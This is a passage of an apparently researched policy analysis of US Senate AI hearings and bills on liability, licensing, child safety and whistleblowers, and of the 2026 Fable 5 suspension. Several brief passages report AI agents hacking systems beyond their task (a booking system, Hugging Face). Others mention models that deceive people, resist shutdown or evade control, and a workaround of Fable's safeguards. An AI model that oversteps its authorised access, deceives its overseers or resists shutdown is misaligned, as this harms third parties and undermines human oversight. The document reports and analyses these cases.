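Blumenthal's next two AI hearings were about harms already under way. At the first, on 10 January 2024, witnesses said AI was hurting local news, spreading misinformation and causing disputes over intellectual property, according to TIME's *Experts Warn Congress of Dangers AI Poses to Journalism* (2024). The New York Times had recently sued OpenAI for copyright infringement.

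The Section 230 bill would not have helped the publishers with such a lawsuit, because Section 230 already has an exception for intellectual property. The framework's disclosure rule would have been more relevant, since a publisher can't easily sue over copying it can't detect. But the framework would give information about training data to users and to companies deploying the systems, and it doesn't mention the people who wrote the data.

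The Times had claimed that strong copyright protection had empowered news gatherers since the nation's founding. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor, replied in *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee* (2024) that the Copyright Act of 1790 covered only maps, charts and books. This weakens the newspaper's historical argument but doesn't settle whether an AI company may train on today's newspapers.

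On 16 April 2024, Blumenthal warned the subcommittee that "a deluge of deception, disinformation and deepfakes" was about to reach the public (Stars and Stripes, 2024). According to Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Explores Deepfakes* (2024), he asked colleagues to advance three measures: the Section 230 bill; the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban deceptive AI-made material about federal candidates; and the draft NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and appearance.

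Liability is poorly suited to protecting elections because the remedy comes too late. If a fake recording appears on the weekend before a vote, a court might award the candidate damages two years later, but it won't rerun the election over a recording whose effect nobody can measure. A ban has some of the same problem unless someone enforces it within hours, but it can at least deter campaigns and broadcasters, whose identities are known.

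Congress eventually acted on sexual deepfakes with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them quickly. In February 2026, it was the only enacted law in Steptoe's tracker of selected AI legislation (Steptoe, 2026). Cruz sponsored the Senate version, the kind of targeted measure he had told Hawley he preferred.

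### The 2025 bills on personal data and AI companions

In July 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. Unlike the Section 230 bill, it would create a new right to sue companies that train AI on people's personal data or copyrighted works without their clear prior consent. This would give Americans the control over data that the framework had promised. Steptoe's February 2026 tracker did not list the bill among enacted laws, and in August Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) still described federal AI legislation as moving slowly.

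The GUARD Act, which the two senators introduced in October 2025, has made more progress. It would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. K-12 Dive reported that youth mental health and media safety groups have urged children and teenagers to avoid AI companions.

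At the Judiciary Committee's meeting on the bill, Hawley mentioned the death of Sewell Setzer, a teenager whose mother had told Congress that chatbots manipulated and sexually groomed him in his last months. Parents of other children who had died or harmed themselves also attended. Blumenthal said of the technology companies, "I'm done with 'trust us,'" according to his office. The committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026.

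A ban avoids the hardest part of a parent's lawsuit, which is proving that the companion caused a death. The government would instead have to show that a company had provided a companion to a minor. But the ban also applies to children who come to no harm. EFF objected that the bill has no way for parents to consent and no appeal when an age check is wrong. It thought the definition of a companion was so unclear that cautious companies might also stop teenagers from using chatbots for homework. Age checks could also lead companies to collect more personal data, a practice the July 2025 bill was meant to restrain.

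The full Senate had not voted on the GUARD Act by late 2026. In August, another Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some of them on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* described a coming clash between these proposals and a House-passed package that several senators considered "toothless".

### Whether lawsuits can deter a catastrophe

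Section 230 has little to do with the worst dangers. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital will have to show that the developer is responsible for what the agent did, not that it published someone else's words. Axios described a smaller example in Australia, where a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

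The main legal dispute is over how much fault a victim must prove. Under a negligence rule, the developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable precautions, while under strict liability it must pay for the harm even if it was careful. In September 2026, after AI companies had disclosed several break-ins by their models, Hawley announced a bill to make developers liable for "reckless" design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so it is harder to prove than negligence. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead, as Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Hawley had also joined Durbin in 2025 on the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the act would let the federal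 government, state attorneys general and private parties sue.

Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer owns $20 billion in assets, and its new model might help someone cause a pandemic that does $2 trillion of damage. An extra safeguard would cost the developer $1 billion, mostly through delay, and would reduce the chance of this pandemic by half a percentage point. On average, the safeguard would save society $10 billion. But the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so the safeguard reduces its expected losses from lawsuits by just $100 million, which is too little to justify the expense if the company considers only those losses.

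Real executives have other reasons to be careful, including their reputations and their own survival. But larger damages awards would not change the calculation, because a company bankrupted by a $2 trillion award couldn't pay $4 trillion either.

Insurance would help if Congress made it compulsory. The safeguard in this example would pay for itself only if victims could collect at least $200 billion, so the developer would need $180 billion of cover on top of its own assets. Its premiums would also have to fall when it added the safeguard. An insurer could inspect developers and charge careless ones more, as insurers do with factories, but it would have to price an event that has never happened. A pandemic would also bring claims on the insurer's life and business policies at the same time, which might leave it unable to pay.

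Victims would then have to prove causation. The person who made the virus might also have used textbooks, a laboratory job and a competitor's chatbot, and the developer could argue that its model had added nothing essential. If the victims had a one-in-four chance of winning, the safeguard would be worth $25 million to the developer instead of $100 million. Company records might show what the model told the user, but there may be no records if the user ran an open-weight model on a private computer. If investigators never identified who released the virus, they might not know that AI had played a part.

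Lawsuits could still improve safety by punishing developers for smaller accidents that have the same causes as larger ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did limited damage, but the failure to contain them could have done far more harm with another target. Ordinary compensation covers only the victim's loss. If courts awarded damages that reflected the wider danger, developers would have a reason to fix the fault before it caused an accident too large for them to pay for.

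At the September 2026 hearing, Hawley said that if an AI product crashed a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank, its makers should be responsible. Blumenthal urged the senators to support the bill he and Hawley had written on testing advanced AI.

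## Arguments for and against licensing advanced AI

Supporters of licensing want the government to step in before harm occurs, because lawsuits can't make a bankrupt company pay for a pandemic. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed early case for doing so, in July, the month Amodei testified. It considered a system in which developers would need a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies.

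The case depends on four premises:

1. Some AI models can cause harm too large for anyone to repair afterwards.
2. Someone can identify those models before they cause it.
3. A regulator can judge them competently.
4. Licensing prevents more harm than it causes.

Refuting any one of these claims undermines the case for licensing, but not necessarily the case for a milder rule. For example, someone who expects regulators to judge models badly might still want them to keep a register of who is training them.

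### Harm too large to repair

Anderljung and colleagues named several abilities that could make a model dangerous enough to regulate. Such a model might let a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, enable catastrophic cyberattacks, or evade human control by deceiving people. They also listed disinformation tailored to each reader, which can do real damage, though the damage is hard to call irreparable.

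The obvious objection is that nobody had seen such a disaster, and the paper accepted that models then in use did not appear to have these abilities. *Rules for Robots*, from the libertarian Competitive Enterprise Institute, borrowed the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" from a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency to describe regulation imposed before anyone has shown that a problem exists. Its examples included licences for advanced AI and a federal AI agency.

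Waiting for evidence is sensible when harm arrives in small amounts. If a toaster catches fire in ten kitchens, the regulator can recall the rest. But the first clear evidence that an AI model can help someone engineer a pandemic might be the pandemic itself. This is a reason not to demand a past example before requiring licences, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely, and a licence imposes burdens even if the disaster never comes. Anderljung and colleagues would count a model's ability as dangerous only if it significantly raised the risk above what it would be without the model.

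Academic supporters of licensing thought that requiring licences for the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risks justified. Two months later, Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4 as an example of a model whose developer should register for a licence. The academic argument therefore supported licensing fewer models, and later, than the senators proposed. By 2026, computer security provided stronger evidence than biology that advanced AI could be dangerous, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, though the damage was limited.

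### Spotting a dangerous model in time

Anderljung and colleagues suggested a very high compute threshold as a first way to pick out models for scrutiny, and cited an estimate of 10^26 arithmetic operations. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

Their own account of how models improve raises a harder problem for licensing. Overall performance rises fairly smoothly with more computing power and data, but particular skills can appear suddenly. They cited unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples, while acknowledging that other researchers dispute the pattern. Users also keep finding new abilities after release. Asking models to reason through problems step by step made some of them much better at solving them, and connecting a model to a search engine or other software can extend what it does without changing the model. If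 developers can miss a dangerous ability in testing, a regulator relying on those tests will sometimes license a dangerous model.

The paper proposed not relying on a single assessment. If a model's assessment was inconclusive, the developer might release it under careful monitoring for perhaps 12 months. Developers would also repeat a lighter assessment every few months to account for new tools and techniques. A licence suits repeated assessment better than a one-off approval does, but finding a problem after release helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model.

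Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence for deployment might not be enough, because some dangers arise before a model is released. They pointed out that the United States already controls some research. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone tests it, and people who handle the most dangerous pathogens must generally register, pass security checks and accept inspections. However, inspectors would find it harder to establish what a partly trained model can do than to count vials in a freezer.

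A compute threshold also becomes less effective as training gets cheaper. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this argument in June 2023 in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They wrote that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same path, one that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, would cost less than $1 million to train. At the hourly prices they quoted, training would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumed a cheap supplier or a bulk discount, though the trend matters more than the exact price. Once hundreds of groups can afford to train a dangerous model, no regulator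 can police them all, and Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most.

A few years could still be valuable, because companies that make DNA to order could start screening every request for dangerous sequences, as Anderljung and colleagues recommended, and software companies could fix more of the flaws in their products. But licensing would then have to be combined with work on countermeasures, and Blumenthal and Hawley dropped Blumenthal's idea of an agency that would pay for that research.

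### Whether a regulator could judge the models

Supporters often compare an AI licence to drug approval. Carpenter (2024), a Harvard scholar who has written a history of the Food and Drug Administration, found that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define because a developer may change a model every few weeks and its customers may connect it to tools the regulator never saw. Experts also disagree so deeply about the possible harms that they can't put reliable probabilities on them, whereas researchers running a drug trial can count how many patients had a heart attack.

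In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief, Guha and colleagues warned that officials can't apply a phrase such as "dangerous capabilities" until someone defines it precisely, which may involve a political choice or be technically impossible. They preferred outside audits under government oversight and reports of adverse events, which would let officials learn about risks and check companies' claims without drastically expanding the government's staff. The argument for a licence is strongest for the worst dangers. Audits could help with those, but incident reports are least useful there because they come only after an incident.

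Anderljung and colleagues conceded that a regulator without enough expertise would depend on the companies for information and might come to serve their interests. They suggested independent experts, rotating jobs within the agency and a waiting period before officials could work for companies they had regulated. The framework's conflict-of-interest rules had the same purpose. None of these measures produces the experts Blumenthal had feared an agency would lack.

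Other critics thought existing bodies were enough. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models before release if companies volunteer them, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done since 2024. The institute favoured a proposal, which would need no new law, for companies to share significantly more capable models with the office a few weeks before release. Guha and colleagues worried that an AI "super-regulator" would duplicate or contradict agencies that already had authority over AI in their own fields.

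Anderljung and colleagues expected sector-specific rules to miss some of the gravest risks, because a person trying to make a virus doesn't belong to a regulated industry. The think tank CNAS (2023) urged Congress to create a body for frontier AI that could enforce minimum standards. Voluntary testing works while the company and the government agree, but a regulator most needs its power when a company believes its model is safe and the testers don't.

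### Capture and the cost to smaller companies

Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the companies' campaign for licences was already a form of regulatory capture. If it succeeded, they wrote, the companies could dismiss critics as outsiders who lacked expertise. The origins of the proposal give this some support. *Frontier AI Regulation* had six lead authors, of whom two worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. The paper compared AI licences to those in the same four industries that Altman had listed in his letter to the committee in June 2023. The authors signed as individuals, and an idea that suits OpenAI can still be correct, but Congress was hearing much the same argument from the company and from a paper its employees had helped write.

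Capture can also work through cost. If a licence cost $20 million in staff, tests and legal advice, it would equal 1% of the budget for a $2 billion training run but 20% for a $100 million one. A high threshold exempts small start-ups, as Altman had promised, but not a company about to catch up with the leaders, which is the competitor they have most reason to fear. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulation can strengthen incumbents and suggested subsidies for smaller organisations.

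With fewer developers, more products would also rely on the same few models. Kapoor and Narayanan described someone who applies for several jobs and is rejected for all of them because every employer uses the same AI tool. A single security flaw could likewise expose thousands of apps.

Opponents of licensing argued both that governments could not enforce a licence and that it would concentrate the industry in a few companies. A rule that everyone ignores can't reduce competition, but both claims can be partly true if honest companies obey while criminals and foreign laboratories don't. That would be the worst outcome for the public. Tax and gun laws have the same problem, and governments keep them because stopping some offenders is worth the burden on everyone else. Whether that holds for AI depends on how many developers could cause a disaster. In 2023 training a leading model cost tens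 of millions of dollars, so regulators would have had few developers to watch, but the number grows every year as costs fall.

### The letter to Meta about LLaMA

On 6 June 2023, three weeks after Altman first appeared before the subcommittee, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA, a language model that his company, Meta, had released in February. Meta had offered the parameters to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week users had posted them on public websites. ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak* identified the message board 4chan and the file-sharing system BitTorrent as channels for the leak. The senators thought Meta's vetting had been minimal, according to Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

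In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2023), the senators raised concerns about spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse and how it was changing its policies. These harms are serious, but police and courts deal with them every day, so LLaMA was weak evidence that some models can cause irreparable harm. It was much better evidence that a release can be irreversible. In March 2023, Stanford researchers retrained LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600, though the result fell short of ChatGPT. They took their model offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the instructions for making another remained public.

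VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that defenders of open models took the letter as a warning. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it part of the "politics of intimidation". He said officials disliked open models because they were hard to control, and that some companies selling closed models would be glad to see a competitor disappear. A letter has no legal force, but one from the chair of a subcommittee considering licences could still make a company reconsider releasing an open model.

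One advantage of open models is that academics can study them without a company's permission, and Anderljung and colleagues said that releasing them could be "an important public good". They compared caution about releasing highly capable models to keeping a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. Kapoor and Narayanan also drew on computer security but concluded that people deal with risks better in the open. The comparison with software flaws doesn't hold for a model that can help make a pathogen, because the human immune system can't be patched overnight as software can.

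A licence would matter most for open-weight models, because a regulator can only block them before release. It would also be hardest to enforce for them, because a developer abroad can publish a model without US approval. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argued that export controls can still reduce the danger if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The Trump administration's voluntary review of frontier models, which it completed in August 2026, excluded open models, according to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026).

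### Foreign competition

An American licence cannot stop DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, two of the Chinese companies developing frontier models. If it delays American companies, they might lose customers to Chinese developers without the world becoming any safer. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) made this argument about the Trump administration's limits on releases, saying they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell abroad.

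The objection is stronger the longer the delay. If American companies are six months ahead, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of their lead, while a year-long review would put them behind. A licence might also protect the lead if it required security that stopped foreign spies from stealing the models. In July 2026 Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argued in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, that the United States could not stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls. But they thought it could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as China and European states do.

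### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest the United States has come to testing these arguments was an executive order on advanced AI that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It called for a voluntary framework for the government to review models for up to 30 days. According to *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licence. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says that Trump had dropped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to China.

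Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought it had probably relied on export regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Those rules let the department send a company a letter that immediately requires an export licence, without public notice or comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein doubted that merely using a model over the internet counted as an export.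 In January the House had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the American and British governments and private organisations.

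Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. MeriTalk reported that the decision followed several weeks of talks and new safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic restored access the next day. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported that the government approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the models broadly the next day.

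Critics on both the left and the right called this system de facto licensing. On the left, the Center for American Progress did so in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On the right, *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted in June on the Foundation for American Innovation's site, described a de facto compulsory licensing or preapproval system. Conner (2026) used similar language in *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October. The administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

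### Discretion, speed and secrecy

The Commerce Department had no published standard that Fable had failed. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over every narrow way around a safeguard would essentially halt new releases across the industry, since no developer could prevent every such workaround. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to loosen contract terms against the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the order by celebrating the Pentagon's earlier break with the company. The officials may have had a sound technical reason, but outsiders could not tell whether the order was a safety decision or a punishment.

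The models were withdrawn within hours and returned after 19 days, and the full release of GPT-5.6 was held up for less than two weeks. The government's speed weakens the objection that governments could never keep pace with AI companies, but it doesn't show that a careful examination can be so quick. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, said the government had not prepared or hired experts, and called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. A sudden withdrawal also harms people who were using the model for good purposes. The think tank CEPA argued that the shutdown had hurt the people who defend computers against attack.

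Some secrecy was reasonable, because a description of how to defeat Fable's safeguards would have helped attackers. But the government also withheld the order and later the framework. According to an article from the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the large technology companies, only the participating companies would see the details. Keeping the rules between the government and the companies under review is what people who worry about regulatory capture would expect. The Center for American Progress was more worried about capture by a president. It imagined an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing the Democrats.

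### What a statute could change

Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that they did not propose this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. The order relied on export law, so it covered only foreigners, and it became a general shutdown by accident. Nobody has shown whether it prevented an attack. HSF Kramer recorded no court challenge, so no judge decided whether the department had the power it used. The episode so far reveals little about how well a regulator with its own scientists, published tests and a duty to explain its decisions would judge a model, or what its licences would cost.

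It is still evidence of how officials use the power to switch off a product. The R Street Institute warned that any later administration could use the same power against any company it found inconvenient. A statute could reduce that danger, but political appointees would still help apply it, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

Rozenshtein drew a different conclusion from the same facts. If the government is going to switch frontier models on and off anyway, he wrote, Congress needs to give it meaningful standards and a defined process. In 2023 critics could compare licensing with an open market, but after June 2026 the alternative might be an unwritten licence. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American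 Progress also accepted a temporary power to restrict models, provided the government disclosed its actions and courts, and possibly Congress, could overturn them.

Such a law would also have to satisfy the courts. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), no existing agency had authority to license models. The First Amendment's protection of free speech might cover some of what models contain or produce, but would not rule out regulation. A licence would need clear standards, prompt decisions and review by a judge. Open-weight models raise the hardest questions, because a ban on publishing their parameters may restrict speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thought a series of Supreme Court rulings had left the federal government little room to regulate them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model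 Weights*, considered it unclear whether parameters are speech, but recommended building free-speech protections into any licence for them. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework has no deadline for licensing decisions and no route of appeal, so a bill that copied it would have been vulnerable to legal challenge even before a court considered whether parameters are speech.

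## The September 2024 hearing with former AI company insiders

Even with clear standards and a right of appeal, a regulator needs to be able to find out what a company has built. In 2023, most of what the subcommittee heard about safety work inside AI companies came from company executives. On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal instead called four people who had left such companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's witness list included no company representative.

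Helen Toner sat on the board of the non-profit that governs OpenAI from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. William Saunders researched safety at OpenAI for three years and resigned in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell founded Google's Ethical AI team and later joined Hugging Face. David Evan Harris worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook, later Meta, from 2018 to 2023. According to Hendrix's transcript, Hawley said the executives who had sat in the same seats always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest" in what they were saying.

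The witnesses all argued that people outside a company can't check its claims about safety, and that people inside it are under pressure to release products quickly. They therefore wanted the law to make companies disclose more and to protect employees who speak up. But former insiders can have grievances, so it matters which of their claims were based on things they had seen.

### What the witnesses had seen

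Saunders (2024) gave the most specific evidence. In *Written Testimony*, he told the senators that for long periods, flaws in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. OpenAI was publicly claiming to take security seriously at the time. Testing the models would not have revealed the problem, because the weakness was in the company's computer systems.

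Saunders also said that OpenAI would start telling customers a release date, which then determined how much safety work the staff could do. One of the company's goals, "maintaining research velocity", made it reluctant to adopt secure systems that would slow researchers down. Saunders had belonged to the Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI systems that might manipulate their supervisors. By the time he testified, the team no longer existed. Its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources.

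Toner was more constrained because she still had confidentiality obligations, so she relied on examples the press had already reported. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve releases, but Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. Later, OpenAI launched its GPT-4o voice assistant the day before a Google event, and some employees worried that they couldn't fully carry out the safety work the company had promised. Toner had left by then, so her account of the GPT-4o launch was secondhand.

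Hawley read Toner a 2023 assurance from Altman that OpenAI tested every new system extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing it, and asked whether that was accurate. Toner said the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but "the question is how much is enough", and who decides. Her answer was more useful to Congress than an accusation of lying would have been, because a company can truthfully say that it tests its products whether its safety team helps to design them or first sees them a couple of weeks before launch.

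Mitchell (2024) explained in *Written Testimony* that Google rewarded people with promotions and pay rises for launching things, and that "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". She and her colleagues responded by making safety work into something they could launch. They invented the model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Harris had heard much the same at Facebook, where an acquaintance avoided teams like his because their members could never show in a performance review what they had prevented. If a company promotes the people who ship products, those people eventually run it, even if nobody is dishonest.

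In *Written Testimony*, Harris (2024) said that both of his former teams had disappeared. He recalled that Facebook showed fewer viral videos in 2018 and lost the audience to TikTok. His experience was mostly in social media, but he attached a New York Times article about AI, based on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers. According to the article, Google's top lawyer proposed a "green lane" to speed up approvals in December 2022, after ChatGPT had alarmed the company. The reviewers got a compromise under which Google would limit the release and call it an experiment. A Google spokeswoman told the newspaper that the review council had no power to decide how products were released.

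### What they expected to happen

Saunders thought artificial general intelligence was plausible in as little as three years. He told Blumenthal he had put the chance of something potentially catastrophic within about three years at 10% or more, though he expected it to take longer. He did not explain how he reached the figure. He also warned that OpenAI's new o1 model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had announced that model seven months after he resigned, so he had not seen this from the inside.

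Toner (2024), in *Written testimony*, mainly reported what other people believed. She said many researchers at the leading companies expected human-level AI within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She quoted Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". She said she did not know how long the country had or how hard such systems would be to control. The beliefs she reported show that the people building the technology did not share Dally's view, stated a year earlier, that the danger was science fiction, but they don't establish when the technology will arrive.

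Mitchell declined to make a forecast because she didn't know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence. She thought that a model was most likely to do something terrible, such as activating weapons while deceiving people about it, if its training data contained similar material, so better study of the data would make the danger predictable. She acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether models can do things that are absent from their data. If they can, a search of the training data might not reveal dangers such as the resistance to shutdown that Bengio had described.

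Harris expected nearer-term harms, including live deepfakes and automated sexual extortion. He said the date of human-level AI might not matter much to the senators, because liability, licensing, registration and labels on AI-made content would help with both present and future dangers. This argument makes it easier to build a coalition, but it is only partly true, since labeling fake pictures does not address the theft of a model.

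The three-year period Saunders gave ends in September 2027. Part of his warning, that advanced AI might carry out cyberattacks on its own, came true before then with the break-in at Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked at the time of the hearing.

### The laws they asked for

Only Harris explicitly called for developers to be licensed. Kennedy asked him, "What good is licensing going to do?" Harris compared it to the licensing of lawyers and doctors, who can no longer practise if they violate their profession's code. When Kennedy asked what the code for AI should contain, Harris said that systems should not harm people, discriminate or give incorrect advice that leads to harm. These are reasonable aims, but an agency would struggle to use them to refuse an application. In 2023, Altman had failed to give Kennedy a list of the thresholds a system would have to meet, and the senators were no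 closer to having one.

Harris also urged the subcommittee not to exempt open-weight models from any AI law. He said companies had lobbied hard for such an exemption in the European Union and would probably ask for one in Washington.

Saunders asked for outside testing before and after release, with the results shared. He also asked for the independent oversight body in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework. He wanted lawmakers to decide in advance what requirements would apply once tests showed a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Otherwise, he said, the decision would come when a company had spent perhaps billions of dollars on a system and badly wanted to release it. He did not specify who would have the power to stop the release.

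Toner praised the framework but recommended lighter measures. She suggested that a federal authority license auditors rather than developers. Approved auditors could check a company's claims against its confidential records without publishing the details. Developers of high-stakes systems would also have to disclose their safety tests, incidents and internal use of models. Disclosing internal use would help with the framework's weakness on models that a company keeps for its own staff. But an audit, like compulsory testing, would not by itself stop a release.

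Mitchell wanted companies to document foreseeable harms before they built large systems. She preferred that laws specify what a company must show, such as equal performance for men and women, rather than how engineers should achieve it. Some of the documents could be shared only with accredited outsiders under confidentiality agreements.

Durbin asked how the government could regulate an industry it didn't understand, a worry Blumenthal had raised in May 2023. Mitchell said that technology companies' million-dollar pay packages made it hard for the government to hire. She suggested that government experts could work inside the companies under confidentiality agreements, and Amodei proposed something similar in 2026. Toner thought people gave up on hiring too easily because of salaries. She said she knew several specialists who wanted to join the government, but that the hiring process was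 impossible and those who got in had to use extremely old computers.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Saunders resigned, he found that OpenAI gave every departing employee an agreement not to criticise the company. According to his testimony in Hendrix's transcript, anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity in OpenAI, and those who signed could not tell anyone about the agreement. Equity can be a large part of a start-up employee's pay, so refusing could be very expensive.

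Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. OpenAI then told former employees it would not enforce the terms. That was a real concession, but an employee deciding whether to speak in 2023 could not have known OpenAI would never carry out the threat.

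In June 2024, Saunders and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Saunders attached to his testimony. They wrote that companies had only weak duties to share safety information with governments and none to share it with the public. They asked the companies to drop agreements that banned risk-related criticism and to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Employees would use that channel first and could go public if it failed. The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

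A company could agree to all this and later change its mind, so Blumenthal asked the witnesses about legal protection. Toner explained that existing whistleblower laws might not apply, because they generally protect people who report illegal conduct and very few laws governed AI development. An employee who revealed that a company had skipped an important safety test might be reporting something legal. Blumenthal called this "a very important point".

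Saunders therefore wanted the law to cover suspected risks to society as well as suspected crimes, and to name someone in government whom employees could contact. But "risk to society" could describe almost any disagreement about a launch, so companies would want some limit on what employees could disclose and to whom. A named official with technical knowledge would help, since employees could report concerns without giving the company's secrets to the press.

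Mitchell was the most pessimistic. Most American workers have no fixed contract, and employers can dismiss them without giving a reason. She wrote that a company could easily punish a whistleblower and claim another reason, which made existing protections "virtually meaningless". She told the senators she had to teach herself when reporting a problem would break a confidentiality agreement. She wanted an agency that employees could call for advice before taking the risk.

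### How Blumenthal used the testimony

Blumenthal opened by recalling that Altman had assured him in his office that there would be safeguards. He said the lesson of social media was "don't trust big tech". He said an AI disaster would hurt the whole industry, as a listeria outbreak hurts a food company, and that the Food and Drug Administration's test of "safety and efficacy" could be a model for AI. Saunders similarly told companies worried about regulation that nothing would harm innovation more than an AI equivalent of Chernobyl.

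Blumenthal sometimes went further than his witnesses. He said that all four had left their companies over safety, but only Saunders gave that reason in his written testimony. He called one to three years "the latest prediction" for human-level AI, but it was the shortest of the estimates Toner had reported. Harris told him a story popular in at least two of the biggest technology companies, in which regulators are a bear and each company needs only to outrun the slowest company. Blumenthal took it to mean that all the companies followed this strategy.

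OpenAI and Anthropic had recently agreed to share their models with the government's AI Safety Institute before and after release, which Toner and Mitchell welcomed. Toner added that most of the testing would happen in private, so Congress would have to ask the institute whether it was getting the access it needed. She also thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities, was a good idea. She was less sure that the company was following it, because OpenAI had reportedly moved the expert in charge to another job.

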